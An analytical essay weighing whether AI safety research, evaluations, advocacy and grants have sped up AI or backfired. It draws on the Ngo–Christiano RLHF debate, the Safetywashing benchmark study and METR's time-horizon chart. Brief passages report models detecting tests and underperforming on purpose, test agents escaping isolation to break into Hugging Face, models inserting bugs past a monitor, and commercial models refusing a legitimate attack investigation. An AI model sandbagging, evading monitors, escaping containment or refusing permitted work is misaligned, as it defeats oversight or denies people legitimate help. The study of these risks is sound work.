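The comparison counts against Christiano only if the larger model had already been through supervised fine-tuning. Ngo inserts a note saying that it had, but the announcement, as he quotes it, mentions only a GPT-3 model. If that was the original GPT-3, the result shows the combined effect of imitation and feedback, and Christiano can attribute much of it to imitation.

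Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation organisation METR, pointed out that OpenAI had trained the small model to please labelers and then asked labelers to grade it, so the result probably exaggerates how much better it was. Ngo at first said this made little difference to his point. When a commenter asked why, he conceded that correcting for it could bring the hundredfold figure "a long way down". He still thought it suspicious that Christiano had helped publish such a striking result shortly before ChatGPT appeared and then left it out when assessing the effects of RLHF.

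The result also shows only which answers people preferred, not that the small model knew more or reasoned better. But people buy what they like, so a method that only made models more pleasant to use could still have attracted the money that built stronger ones. Ngo points to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which he says was not trained with RLHF. He thinks its erratic behavior suggests that RLHF was important for making ChatGPT fit for public use. Another commenter argues more generally that a company that can't align a model can't deploy it, and that without deployment it struggles to pay for the next one.

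Human feedback probably made usable chatbots available sooner. Christiano could be right that OpenAI would have built them without it after some delay, but nothing in the exchange shows whether that delay would have been weeks or years.

### Whether early progress avoids a jump later

Christiano also made an argument by which the research could be justified even if it did speed up AI. An *overhang* exists when AI systems are much weaker than the available hardware, money and knowledge would allow. If researchers hold back, these resources build up, and progress comes suddenly once somebody uses them. Christiano argued that avoiding RLHF would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, slowing progress for a while but "leading to faster and more abrupt change later". Similarly, he would prefer the training runs that produce transformative AI to cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion,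 because spending that has been kept low can still rise very quickly.

A commenter who defended this argument thought Ngo had misread it. Everyone agrees that faster progress now makes dangerous AI arrive sooner, but the argument is that the last stretch, from nearly dangerous systems to dangerous ones, will take longer because it will begin when less hardware exists. A month then may be worth more than a month now, since researchers will have realistic systems to study and politicians will have something concrete to worry about.

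Ngo starts from the simpler idea that earlier work lets people do more later. An overhang changes this only if some other input then holds progress back. But people concerned with safety have found reasons to speed up algorithms, investment and public awareness of AI, each time assuming that something else would be the limit. Ngo calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps". Hardware was the best candidate for a real limit, but the AI boom has since brought huge investment in it.

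He also notes that many of the same people now take seriously a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software without needing more chips. The commenter replied that this process too would run more slowly with fewer chips. Someone else answered that hardware investment now seems likely to be growing fastest just when AI systems start improving themselves. If so, the attempt to use up the overhang early came at nearly the worst possible time.

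Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team and defends much of the research, told Ngo that the overhang arguments seemed "bad or half-baked in retrospect". The overhang argument is coherent, but it works best if AI products don't affect how fast the supply of chips grows. ChatGPT gave companies a reason to buy far more chips, so it did not simply use up a fixed stock.

### Corrections, and the case for the benefits

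Ngo complains that a community that set out to advance alignment faster than capabilities did roughly the opposite, and that its members made excuses for it. He does not claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world, which he says would require a kind of reasoning about large-scale consequences that he can't do reliably. Donors who cite his history as proof that safety research did net harm therefore go further than he does. He offers evidence of a large side effect and of bad reasoning about it, but he does not estimate the research's benefits.

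Readers corrected Ngo on some points, including his claim that Amodei was unwilling to hold back even OpenAI's paper on "scaling laws", which showed how predictably language models improve as they grow. Commenters replied that OpenAI had kept the work unpublished for about six months, and one reported hearing from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo withdrew the claim.

Another commenter recalled that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk and a severe critic of most alignment research, had liked the RLHF paper. He had actually liked a later paper on summarising text, because it measured how its method broke down when pushed too far. Even so, Ngo said the news moved him a little towards thinking that the research was "a reasonable bet at the time". If it was, the outcome was bad luck, and the case is less useful to a donor who wants to know whether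 safety researchers can judge their own projects.

Marks gave the fullest defence. He said he would have made the same choices as Christiano, and that he ought to change his own work if those choices had made things worse. He accepted many of Ngo's examples of acceleration but thought Ngo was treating the benefits as close to zero. Marks argued that current AI systems could do much more damage but mostly don't. He added that they write out something like their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor, and that they are somewhat useful for investigating how AI systems behave. He thought building AI out of language models had probably contributed to all of this.

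He also defended RLHF as a necessary baseline. A researcher who tries a more elaborate oversight method without first testing the simple one can't tell whether the elaborate part helped.

Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected but attributed most of this to luck. Marks has an interest in defending work like his own, and Ngo is promoting a different kind of research. Neither estimated how much the research had reduced the risk, so their exchange can't show which effect was larger.

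### Attempts to measure the overlap

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) warned that naive attempts to make AI safer could backfire, and proposed that researchers aim to improve the balance between safety and general capabilities. By this standard, a project that makes a model safer only by making it more capable in general deserves little credit, because ordinary AI development would have done the same.

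Hendrycks and Mazeika later contributed to a larger empirical study, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which examined whether the tests researchers use to track safety measure anything separate from capability. The team collected the scores of 26 chat models on general tests such as mathematics problems and exam questions. Each model's capabilities score was the single weighted combination of these scores on which the models differed most, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation among them. The team then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the same order, and −100% means the reverse.

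Some of their results follow. A higher score always means a safer model, so a negative figure means that stronger models did worse.

| Safety test | What it rewards | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in oversight research) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
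| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make weapons | −87.5% |

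Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests largely measured general capability. A company can improve its results on such tests just by training a bigger model and then present the improvement as progress on safety, which they call "safetywashing". One test, MT-Bench, measures roughly what human feedback trains a model to do. Its correlation with general capability was almost as high as the 81.5% they cite between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American university entrance exams.

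These correlations show which scores rise together from one model to another, but not what any piece of research did. A new technique might raise a model's MT-Bench score without making it better at mathematics, and the correlation across 26 models could still be 79%. A donor therefore can't use the study to work out how far a given grant sped up AI. Ren and colleagues also acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't make a test worthwhile. The study is more useful for identifying problems that get worse or stay the same as models grow, such as sycophancy and jailbreaks, because AI companies won't fix those simply by building bigger models.

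The study's correlations may also be out of date, because companies have changed their training methods since it was done. The models it covered included Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, which came out in early 2024. When a co-author cited the study in reply to Ngo in 2026, a reader asked for figures on models from 2025 and 2026.

Ren and colleagues also suspect that funders add to the problem. Researchers have an incentive to describe capabilities work as safety work when they apply for grants, and work by a well-known safety team tends to count as safety research whatever its content. Funders may also fail to reward restraint. Jan Kulveit, who works with a research group in Prague, told Ngo that in early 2023 his group discussed several easy ways to make language models more capable but chose not to write about them. He said that people who hold back get almost no credit. The group had trouble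 finding money and keeping staff in the years that followed, though its funding has since increased.

### How much acceleration a project can afford

Whether a capabilities externality makes a project harmful on balance depends on how much time it costs and how much safety it buys. Suppose that each month of lost preparation adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of an AI catastrophe, and that a research project lowers the chance by 0.2 points because its results make AI systems safer. The overall change in risk, in percentage points, is then

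0.1 × months of acceleration − 0.2

The project has no net effect on the risk if it brings dangerous AI forward by two months. It lowers the risk by 0.1 points if the change is one month and raises it by 0.1 points if the change is three. These figures are invented, but anyone who says that a project was good or bad on balance is relying on some figures like these.

The formula should count only the months that the project caused. If a company would have found the same technique five months later, the project cannot have sped up progress by more than five months, and it may not have sped it up at all if something else was holding the company up. But the company would then also have had the safety benefit five months later, so the 0.2 points must shrink too. A commenter complained to Ngo that people who think faster progress makes AI safer commit "a kind of accounting fraud" by claiming credit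 for the good effects of their work and treating the bad ones as inevitable. Critics can make the opposite mistake by blaming researchers for the whole chatbot boom while assuming that somebody else would have made the models safe.

If Christiano is right about overhangs, the project can speed up AI by more before it does net harm. Suppose it removes five months from the early period but adds one month to the final stretch, where a month reduces risk three times as much as an ordinary one. Dangerous AI then arrives four months sooner. Losing the five early months adds 0.5 points of risk and the extra late month removes 0.3, for a net increase of 0.2 points, which the project's benefit exactly offsets. The project therefore breaks even at four months of acceleration instead of two.

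One of Ngo's commenters guessed that the whole AI safety community had brought AI progress forward by two to four years at most. At 0.1 percentage points of risk a month, that adds 2.4 to 4.8 points, or about a quarter to a half of the 10% risk in the first section's example. The field's work would have had to reduce the risk by at least that much to be worth it. A single research stipend would probably add too little risk to notice, because very few projects affect the pace of the whole industry. If RLHF did harm on this scale, it was because all the leading companies adopted it.

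### Automating alignment research

The same dispute has now arisen over training AI systems to do alignment research. Ngo says Anthropic has pushed hard in this direction over the past year.

Marks described the plan behind it as a series of steps in which each generation of AI systems must not take over and must help people make the next generation safe. To help, each generation must be good enough at the work and must not sabotage it. If the plan has any chance of working, small improvements to current systems are valuable because each makes the next step a little more likely to succeed. Another commenter added that if AI systems will eventually do most of the alignment work, making them more capable is partly an investment in safety. A project could then be worthwhile even if it advances capabilities more than alignment in the short run.

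Ngo objects that a system trained to be good at alignment research will be good at capabilities research too. He suspects that if companies had tried to train such a system a few years ago, the work could have led to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and have greatly increased what AI can do. He also told Marks that developers have no reliable way to tell how close a system is to taking over, so the plan could appear to be working until it failed. A commenter who had been on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team wished that people making models better at conceptual research for the sake of alignment would stop.

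Even if automating research sped up alignment and capabilities equally, it could leave people worse off. Suppose dangerous AI is 24 months away and automation doubles the speed of both kinds of research. Researchers still finish 24 months' worth of alignment work before dangerous AI arrives, but legislators and regulators, who work at their old pace, have only 12 months to prepare instead of 24. To avoid this, automation has to speed up alignment more than capabilities, or governments have to use AI to move faster too.

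It also matters who would do the work otherwise. Another commenter argued that companies will solve any safety problem that is obvious and bad for business, so solving it for them sooner adds nothing and may only help them move faster. Someone else replied that a problem can be obvious enough for a company to work on but not obvious enough to make the world stop until it is solved. Marks accepted that a company can often get people who don't care much about safety to do the alignment work that also improves its products. He told Ngo that he now publishes less of his research, partly because some of it makes Anthropic's models more valuable and publishing it would mean arguing with colleagues who don't want to help competitors.

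## Publicity, false reassurance and political backlash

Donors also pay people to warn about AI, measure its progress and advise governments. This work can do harm even if it doesn't fund an AI company or improve an AI system. Warnings about powerful AI can persuade people to build it. Safety teams and tests can make a company look safer than it is, so others stop worrying too soon. Policy work can lead to bad laws or turn politicians against AI safety.

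### Warnings that attracted founders

By February 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky had spent more than twenty years warning that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what a skilled person can, would probably kill everyone. That month Sam Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". In the same tweet, Altman credited him with helping DeepMind get funding and called him "critical in the decision to start openai". Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023) reproduces the tweet.

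Altman knows why he helped to start OpenAI, so his word is some evidence on that point. But he also joked that Yudkowsky might deserve the Nobel Peace Prize, and the philosopher Émile Torres, in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, thinks Altman was partly trolling. As the head of an AI company, Altman also stood to benefit from pointing out that one of its best-known critics had helped to bring it about.

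The claim about DeepMind is easier to check. In 2006 Yudkowsky, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel founded the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on advanced AI. In Sebastian Mallaby's account, as retold in millicosm's *Book Review*, Shane Legg took his DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Thiel became DeepMind's first large investor. Torres puts Thiel's investment at $1.85 million, while Business Insider, citing the *New York Times*, puts it at about $2.25 million. Jaan Tallinn invested only in later rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company, as he points out in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*.

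According to Business Insider, Hassabis had spent a year preparing to meet Thiel and had planned to win him over by talking about chess. So he already wanted to start the company, and the Summit gave him a way to reach an investor. Torres argues that DeepMind might not have got started without the Summit, "or at least not when it did". The claim about timing is much easier to believe, because a founder that determined would probably have found Thiel or another investor eventually, though perhaps much later.

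Yudkowsky's early work promoted AGI as well as warning about it. In 2001 he set up a mailing list, to which Legg contributed, whose advertised topics included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity", the point at which AI begins to redesign itself. Some of the interest he created therefore came from promoting AGI, whereas a donor today would be paying only for warnings. By 2023 Yudkowsky was telling people not to build such systems at all.

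Even an unambiguous warning can have the wrong effect on some people who believe it. In early 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tallinn co-founded, asking companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Four months later he announced a new AI company, xAI. The letter probably did not give him the idea, since he had co-founded OpenAI in 2015. But he evidently saw no contradiction between fearing AGI and building it. Torres argues that many people who fear AGI assume somebody will build it and would rather build it themselves.

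Torres goes too far in finding it plausible that there would be no race to build AGI without these people. Universities and large technology companies were making fast progress in machine learning during the same years, and the companies had commercial reasons to continue. Karnofsky's defence of OpenAI, that a less careful company might have taken its place, could apply to these other founders too.

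### Warnings, charts and investment

Leopold Aschenbrenner based a hedge fund on his essay warning about AGI (Goldman, 2026). He had worked for FTX's philanthropic fund and then for OpenAI, which fired him after about a year. He published the 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness*, in June 2024. According to Fortune (2025), he wanted governments and investors to recognise how soon AGI might arrive and what was at stake if the United States fell behind. His hedge fund had more than $1.5 billion under management by March 2026 (Goldman, 2026), but it nearly collapsed in July 2026, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*.

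This is good evidence that a belief about AGI can influence investment, but weaker evidence that such a belief speeds up AI development. When a fund buys existing shares, it pays the previous owners, and the company gains only if a higher share price helps it raise money later. Aschenbrenner also addressed investors directly, which most safety advocates do not do.

METR's "time-horizon" chart is more relevant to donors because private philanthropy provides most of METR's funding. METR pays experts to do programming tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. The chart plots the task length, measured by how long the experts took, at which an agent succeeds about half the time. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), reprinted from the *New York Times*, reports that this length had been doubling about every seven months and was now doubling every three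 or four. The article describes investors studying the chart closely and AI companies competing to top it. It suggests that it may be "only a slight exaggeration" to say the chart supports the world's stock markets, but gives no figures for the chart's effect on investment.

Some investors do use the chart. The venture-capital firm Sequoia cites METR in *2026* (2026) and writes that if there is "one exponential curve to bet on", it is the performance of agents on long tasks. The essay *Measuring is not enough anymore* infers that the chart has probably increased venture funding, since venture capitalists tend to copy one another. Its author once wrote a task for METR's tests and is now less proud of it.

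The essay compares the chart to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a steady rate. Chip companies came to treat the law as a schedule. Gordon Moore said in 2000 that "everybody invests to move at least as fast as that curve suggests".

A commenter replied that METR published the chart only in March 2025, too late to affect any model up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and that scaling laws do not depend on anyone's will. The commenter is right about the timing, but the chart could still have affected investment afterwards. Investors decide how much computing power to pay for, even though nobody can choose how much improvement a given amount will bring.

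*How to game the METR plot* also suggests that the chart has influenced large investments, but acknowledges that this is a suspicion based on anecdotes, not boardroom experience. None of these sources includes a measurement of the chart's effect on investment. They show that investors liked the chart, but those who cite it may have already decided to invest because AI products were selling well.

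Even a very small effect would matter. If AI companies and their suppliers planned to spend $500 billion and the chart raised that by 0.1%, it would add $500 million, more than Coefficient Giving spent on AI safety in 2025. Nobody could detect such a change in the spending figures. But not all of METR's work encourages more spending. Sceptics of the AI boom cited its randomized trial, in which programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower. METR later estimated that the tools were saving programmers about 20% of their time.

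Critics have long suspected that AI companies use warnings as advertising. An article in Undark says "doomsaying is great marketing" because it suggests that a technology powerful enough to end the world must be worth having. By September 2026 it was less clear that such warnings worked as marketing. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observes that when companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions on faster development, critics see hypocrisy or fear-based marketing. If readers now discount these warnings, the companies gain less from them, but independent researchers may also find it harder to get people to listen.

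Governments may respond to warnings about a dangerous technology by trying to build it first. The Undark article suggests that American policymakers who believe AI is extremely powerful may conclude that China must not build it before they do. henryaj, in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, compares this with the case of Leo Szilard, the physicist who realised that a nuclear chain reaction could power a bomb. Szilard at first kept his findings quiet and urged colleagues to do the same, but once he thought Germany was working on a bomb, he pressed the American government to build one. henryaj thinks American efforts to stay ahead in AI may have started a race with China, but concedes that nobody knows what would have happened otherwise.

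### Companies that look safer than they are

Critics also use "safety-washing" more broadly than Ren and colleagues do in their benchmark study, to mean safety work that improves a company's reputation more than its conduct. Schmied lists it among the ways AI safety work could do harm. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller, commenting on that list, considered it the most important. He accused companies such as Anthropic of recruiting naive young effective altruists for safety work that amounts to little more than "corporate virtue-signaling".

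False reassurance does harm only if someone believes it and acts less cautiously as a result. A regulator might leave a company alone, or a worried engineer might agree to work there. Suppose that 10 new models are dangerous and a test catches 7 of them, which the companies hold back. Three reach the public instead of ten. The test still backfires if people trust the approved models so much that each dangerous one does more than 3⅓ times the damage it would have done without the test. If the test catches only 2 of the 10, an increase of just over 25% is enough. A weak test is therefore much more likely to backfire than a strong one, unless everyone knows that it is weak.

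OpenAI's 2023 promise of computing power for its alignment team is a plausible case of false reassurance, since the company disbanded the team a year later. Anyone who joined or defended OpenAI because of the promise relied on a commitment that did not last. But the promise also gave critics a definite standard to hold the company to.

A reassuring test result could mean only that the model detected the test. The Star's article reports that some of the most powerful models can recognise when someone is testing them and may change their behaviour, and that researchers have seen models perform badly on purpose. Results can also depend on the method. METR (2026) cautions that different conventions for timing human experts could change a model's time horizon by a factor of more than 1.25. If a company promised extra precautions above a certain time horizon, the choice of convention could determine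 whether it had to take them.

Testing can also cause harm directly, and safeguards can hinder the response. In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. OpenAI later concluded that the attackers were probably its own agents, which it had been testing for hacking ability in a supposedly isolated environment. According to henryaj, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company used GLM 5.2, a freely downloadable model, instead.

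OpenAI, not a charity, ran that test, and independent evaluators might well have found the fault in its isolation sooner. One such evaluator, METR, receives free computing credits from AI companies but no money. It studies how well AI systems can do harm in secret by telling a model to slip a bug into its work while another AI system monitors it for misbehaviour. Such research can expose false reassurance, provided evaluators publish bad results as readily as good ones.

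### Rules, backlash and the funders' money

AI policy often has no obviously safe direction. Schmied points out that concentrating control over AI makes authoritarian rule more likely, while spreading it widely makes misuse more likely. Holden Karnofsky, whom Schmied quotes, thinks most work touching on policy pushes one way or the other and so has a high chance of doing harm. He counts alignment research as such work, because governments will consider how well it seems to be going.

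A law requiring expensive tests could keep a dangerous model off the market but leave control of AI to the few companies that can afford to comply. Critics began to warn of this concentration soon after ChatGPT appeared. CMSWire's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback*, published in 2023, suggests that people who sincerely feared AI were helping large companies and endangering open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify.

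In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics said the fellows drew attention to speculative dangers, and that rules aimed at those dangers could favour OpenAI and Anthropic, to which Open Philanthropy had ties. Two months later Politico reported that RAND, a research institute also funded by Open Philanthropy, had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. The order required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results.

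President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. He had campaigned against it as a burden on innovation, and he could have made that objection no matter who had paid for the advice. The criticism of Open Philanthropy may have made the order easier to attack, but the revocation doesn't show that the money backfired. If the grants helped to produce the order, which lasted about fifteen months, they may have achieved less than the funder hoped.

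In California, the political arm of the non-profit Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after strong industry opposition. He argued, among other things, that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The fight over the first bill may have set advocates back a year and hardened their opponents, or it may have made SB 53 possible.

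In August 2025 those opponents, including the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict AI rules. A policy grant can therefore provoke opponents to spend more than the grant itself. But companies facing costly regulation have good reason to lobby against it anyway, so donors are responsible at most for the extra spending that their campaigns provoked.

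Peter Thiel's hostility is stranger, since he helped found the Singularity Summit. "The Antichrist probably presents as a great humanitarian," he said, and went on to mention effective altruists. *EA as Antichrist* explains that he means this literally. He thinks the Antichrist will promise peace and safety while creating a stagnant global state, and that AI is the only promising way to avoid stagnation. Torres, who does not share Thiel's hopes for AI, also wants policymakers to stop listening to the safety movement and objects that Tallinn joined a United Nations advisory body on AI. Funders may therefore face opposition both from people who think they are slowing AI and from people who blame them for speeding it up.

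Advocates can make this worse by how they write. In March 2023 Yudkowsky proposed in TIME an international agreement to halt AI development that would allow governments to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He was describing how a treaty would be enforced, but Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* renders the message as "data centers should be bombed". Opponents can use a proposal this easy to caricature as a reason to dismiss milder ones. One commenter on Schmied's list also worried that somebody convinced by such arguments might turn to violence.

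Another common complaint is that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI is already doing. In a Scientific American article, critics accuse AI companies of using pseudoscientific reports to direct regulators towards "imaginary scenarios". Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares the industry with the American cigarette companies that met in 1953 and decided to call for more research to avoid regulation. He argues that AI companies instead flood the debate with possible future dangers.

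There is some data on whether concern about extinction from AI has reduced the attention or money going to present harms. *Attention on existential risk from AI* examines new policies, internet searches, the online followings of people who work on present harms, and the funding of organisations that work on them, along with parallels from environmentalism. None of this evidence is conclusive, but overall it gives some reason to think that there had been no such reduction. Concern about both extinction and present harms may have grown because more people were talking about AI.

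### Credit for awareness, laws and calls to slow down

Defenders of this work can point to changes. Yudkowsky told TIME (2023) that when he began giving interviews in February 2023, he expected to be "a tiny voice shouting into the void". Within months his article had come up at a White House press briefing and he had given a TED talk. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* reports that in May 2023 more than 350 people, including Altman and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety about the risk of extinction. SB 53 followed two years later.

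In 2026, people who run AI companies began calling for a slower pace. That summer, henryaj wrote that the heads of almost every leading AI company wanted an international agreement to slow or pause development. But henryaj thought Hassabis's proposal, an American regulator to which companies could choose to submit their models, was much too weak. In September, Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman said he agreed with it.

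It is hard to say how much of this the advocates caused. The Future of Life Institute published its letter four months after ChatGPT came out and in the same month as GPT-4, either of which could have alarmed people on its own. Amodei's essay came two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Company leaders may have learned from years of warnings how to interpret such an event, or the event alone may have been enough. Nor can we observe what would have happened in California if nobody had funded the Center for AI Safety.

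Blame is no easier to assign than credit, for the same reasons. ChatGPT's success could have brought investors into AI without METR's chart, and Hassabis could have found Thiel without the Summit. Someone who credits advocates with SB 53 because they campaigned for it should accept similarly loose evidence that METR's chart attracted investors. Claims of harm and claims of benefit also both rely on insiders' accounts of who or what influenced them, such as Altman's tweet or a legislator's remark that a report changed their mind. These accounts are useful, but people often misremember why they made a decision or prefer to give a flattering reason.

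The effects are also hard to separate because the same publication reaches everyone. Sequoia's partners and government advisers can read the same METR chart and draw opposite conclusions. *Measuring is not enough anymore* concedes that governments seem to learn from the chart and may use the information better than companies do, but still guesses that the chart has raised the risk on balance. The essay recommends research whose results tell developers what to change, such as tests of whether people can monitor an AI system's reasoning. A poor result on such a test gives the developer a specific fault to correct but is of little use to an investor.

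## How likely a new AI safety grant is to do harm

Nobody has measured how often AI safety grants backfire. A few people in the field have offered probabilities, but these are judgements about different questions.

The gloomiest estimate is Holden Karnofsky's, though it concerns people's actions, including his own, rather than grants. Schmied quotes him as saying the odds that those actions turn out well are "worse than 51/49" and expecting them to get closer to even as people discover more indirect effects of their actions. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic (80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*). Schmied's own 60% estimate covers everything the field has done so far. Schmied says he has no properly considered view and that it would take little to change his mind.

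Linch, the Long-Term Future Fund manager who answered the worried donor in 2023, doubted that anything people do for the sake of the long-term future could have more than about a 60% or 70% chance of turning out well. Any specific plan, such as persuading a particular senator to support a particular bill, works only if a long series of things goes right. Linch also asked readers not to take the numbers literally, since almost anything from slightly above 50% to about 90% seemed defensible. The field's record had little influence on these numbers, since Linch would have given similar ones in 2017, before most of the damage.

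None of these figures is the chance that the next research stipend will do harm. To estimate that, a funder would have to review its past grants and count the harmful ones. Linch admitted that the Long-Term Future Fund had not tracked its harmful grants well. It could not have listed its ten worst grants with an estimate of the damage, though it was working on this.

The figures also don't distinguish minor harm from serious harm. A grant whose only lasting effect is to waste somebody else's afternoon counts as harmful. Most grants have many small effects that nobody can predict, so one would expect near-even odds of harm even if disasters were very rare. A donor weighing the first two premises needs to know the chance of serious harm, which Karnofsky, Schmied and Linch don't give.

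### Whether past harm predicts future harm

In March 2026, Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* argued that more people should recruit and train others for the field. Bergal works on the Coefficient Giving team that funds this work, which gave away more than $150 million in 2025. A commenter replied that earlier work of this kind had, loosely speaking, produced DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The commenter thought capacity building has probably done far more harm than good if those companies are counted.

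Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found this plausible but not obvious. He argued that anyone who counts the harms so broadly must also count benefits such as having a group of people who worried publicly about AI for years and whom others now ask for advice. Bergal largely agreed. She thought that without this movement the world would be facing the same dangers with less understanding and little extra time.

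She also argued that a new grant can speed up AI far less than a past grant could, because so much money and interest now goes into AI for reasons unrelated to safety. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion that year on capital projects, mainly AI infrastructure. Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants for the year, about $1 billion, would cover roughly twelve hours of that spending, and an average Long-Term Future Fund grant of $43,000 would cover two seconds. By contrast, one year's instalment of Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI was worth nearly a third of OpenAI's expenses.

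This is a strong argument about cash, but Ryan Greenblatt's estimates for OpenAI suggest that people mattered much more than cash, and ideas may matter more too. An idea is worth more to a bigger industry. Suppose a safety researcher publishes a trick that makes AI development 1% cheaper. It would have been worth $320,000 a year to OpenAI in 2017, when its expenses were about $32 million, but would be worth about $7 billion a year to companies spending $725 billion. A bigger industry also has more people looking for the same trick, so somebody else would probably find it sooner. But even if publication brought it forward by only two months, the companies would gain about $1.2 billion, more than Coefficient Giving's whole AI safety budget. Very few safety papers contain such a trick, though a funder may not be able to tell in advance which ones will.

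Richard Ngo believes that the motives behind the earlier mistakes persist. In *What just happened?* he argues that many people in the field want to do something that feels important, and that the most powerful ways to act tend to bring money and prestige. His recent examples include safety advocates working to get American visas for AI researchers, and others considering a push for a Europe-wide AI project. He also mentions that Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund put $400 million into relieving a shortage in chip production. In *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, Ngo names four current strategies that he expects to repeat old errors, including trying to convince the American government to take AGI much more seriously and trusting Anthropic as people once trusted OpenAI.

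The companies' size makes a new grant unlikely to speed AI up as much as the early ones may have done, but it hasn't made people better at judging their own projects. If anything, the temptation to overrate those projects has grown as funding has increased. *Building the field of AI safety* lists a September 2026 announcement that Kairos, which runs training programmes, had raised $50 million.

### How the risks differ by type of grant

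A single probability for "AI safety grants" hides large differences between them.

| Type of grant | Likely route to harm | What a funder can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training for jobs at AI companies | Graduates end up making AI more powerful | Where earlier graduates work now |
| Alignment research | The results improve AI products | Whether companies would want the results for commercial reasons |
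| Evaluations | Weak tests reassure people, or high scores attract investors | Whether the evaluator publishes bad results |
| Policy work | A bad law, or a backlash against a good one | What independent experts and opponents say about the proposal |
| Advocacy for a pause | The issue becomes partisan, or a pause comes at the wrong time | How people who don't already agree react |

Habryka claims that he can predict fairly well which capacity-building projects will do harm, although he expects exceptions. He asks whether a project sends people to places that reward building more powerful AI or becoming personally powerful, or to positions where their main incentive is to help people understand what is happening. By this test, training for company jobs is the worst type in the table.

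Training programmes seem to change careers. In 2023 Bergal's team asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had influenced them most. Of these, 60% listed a programme or organisation the team was funding among their top four influences. Bergal cautions that the funder ran the survey itself and found some respondents through groups that do this work. But if the result is roughly right, a badly chosen programme could also change many careers for the worse.

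The best figures on where people end up working are for MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors. A commenter on Bergal's essay cited a study of MATS alumni in which 49% were working on alignment or on controlling AI systems, 29% were doing independent alignment research, and 1.4% were working on capabilities. Another commenter, who called them "our alumni", gave a less favorable ratio of eight safety jobs to one capabilities job, based on data that follow people over time. The same commenter guessed that MATS would break even if it produced a hundred capabilities researchers for each safety researcher, and thought ten for each was also reasonable.

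These guesses put MATS very far from doing net harm. The reasoning is that far fewer people work on safety, so each newcomer adds proportionally more. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a programme that adds 500 to each group enlarges the first by 5% and the second by 50%. But the ratio of eight to one is right only if everyone in a safety job makes AI safer. If half of them mainly help companies build better products, MATS adds four people who make AI safer for every five who advance capabilities. It would still do net good if one good safety researcher outweighs ten capabilities researchers, but it would do net harm if the two are about equally influential. Nobody in the exchange offered evidence on their relative influence.

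Alignment research could do harm even if it doesn't speed up AI development. Schmied points out that if future AI systems have feelings or interests, methods for controlling them might cause suffering on a large scale. Reliable control could also help a few people seize power, and Schmied thinks a takeover by humans might be worse than one by AI. Another researcher trusted only two areas of safety work to do good: the mathematical theory of agents and attempts to understand what happens inside AI models. He was unsure whether evaluations and nearly all governance work were good or bad even on average. Theory is hard to turn into a product, which makes it safer in that respect, but it may also take too long to be useful.

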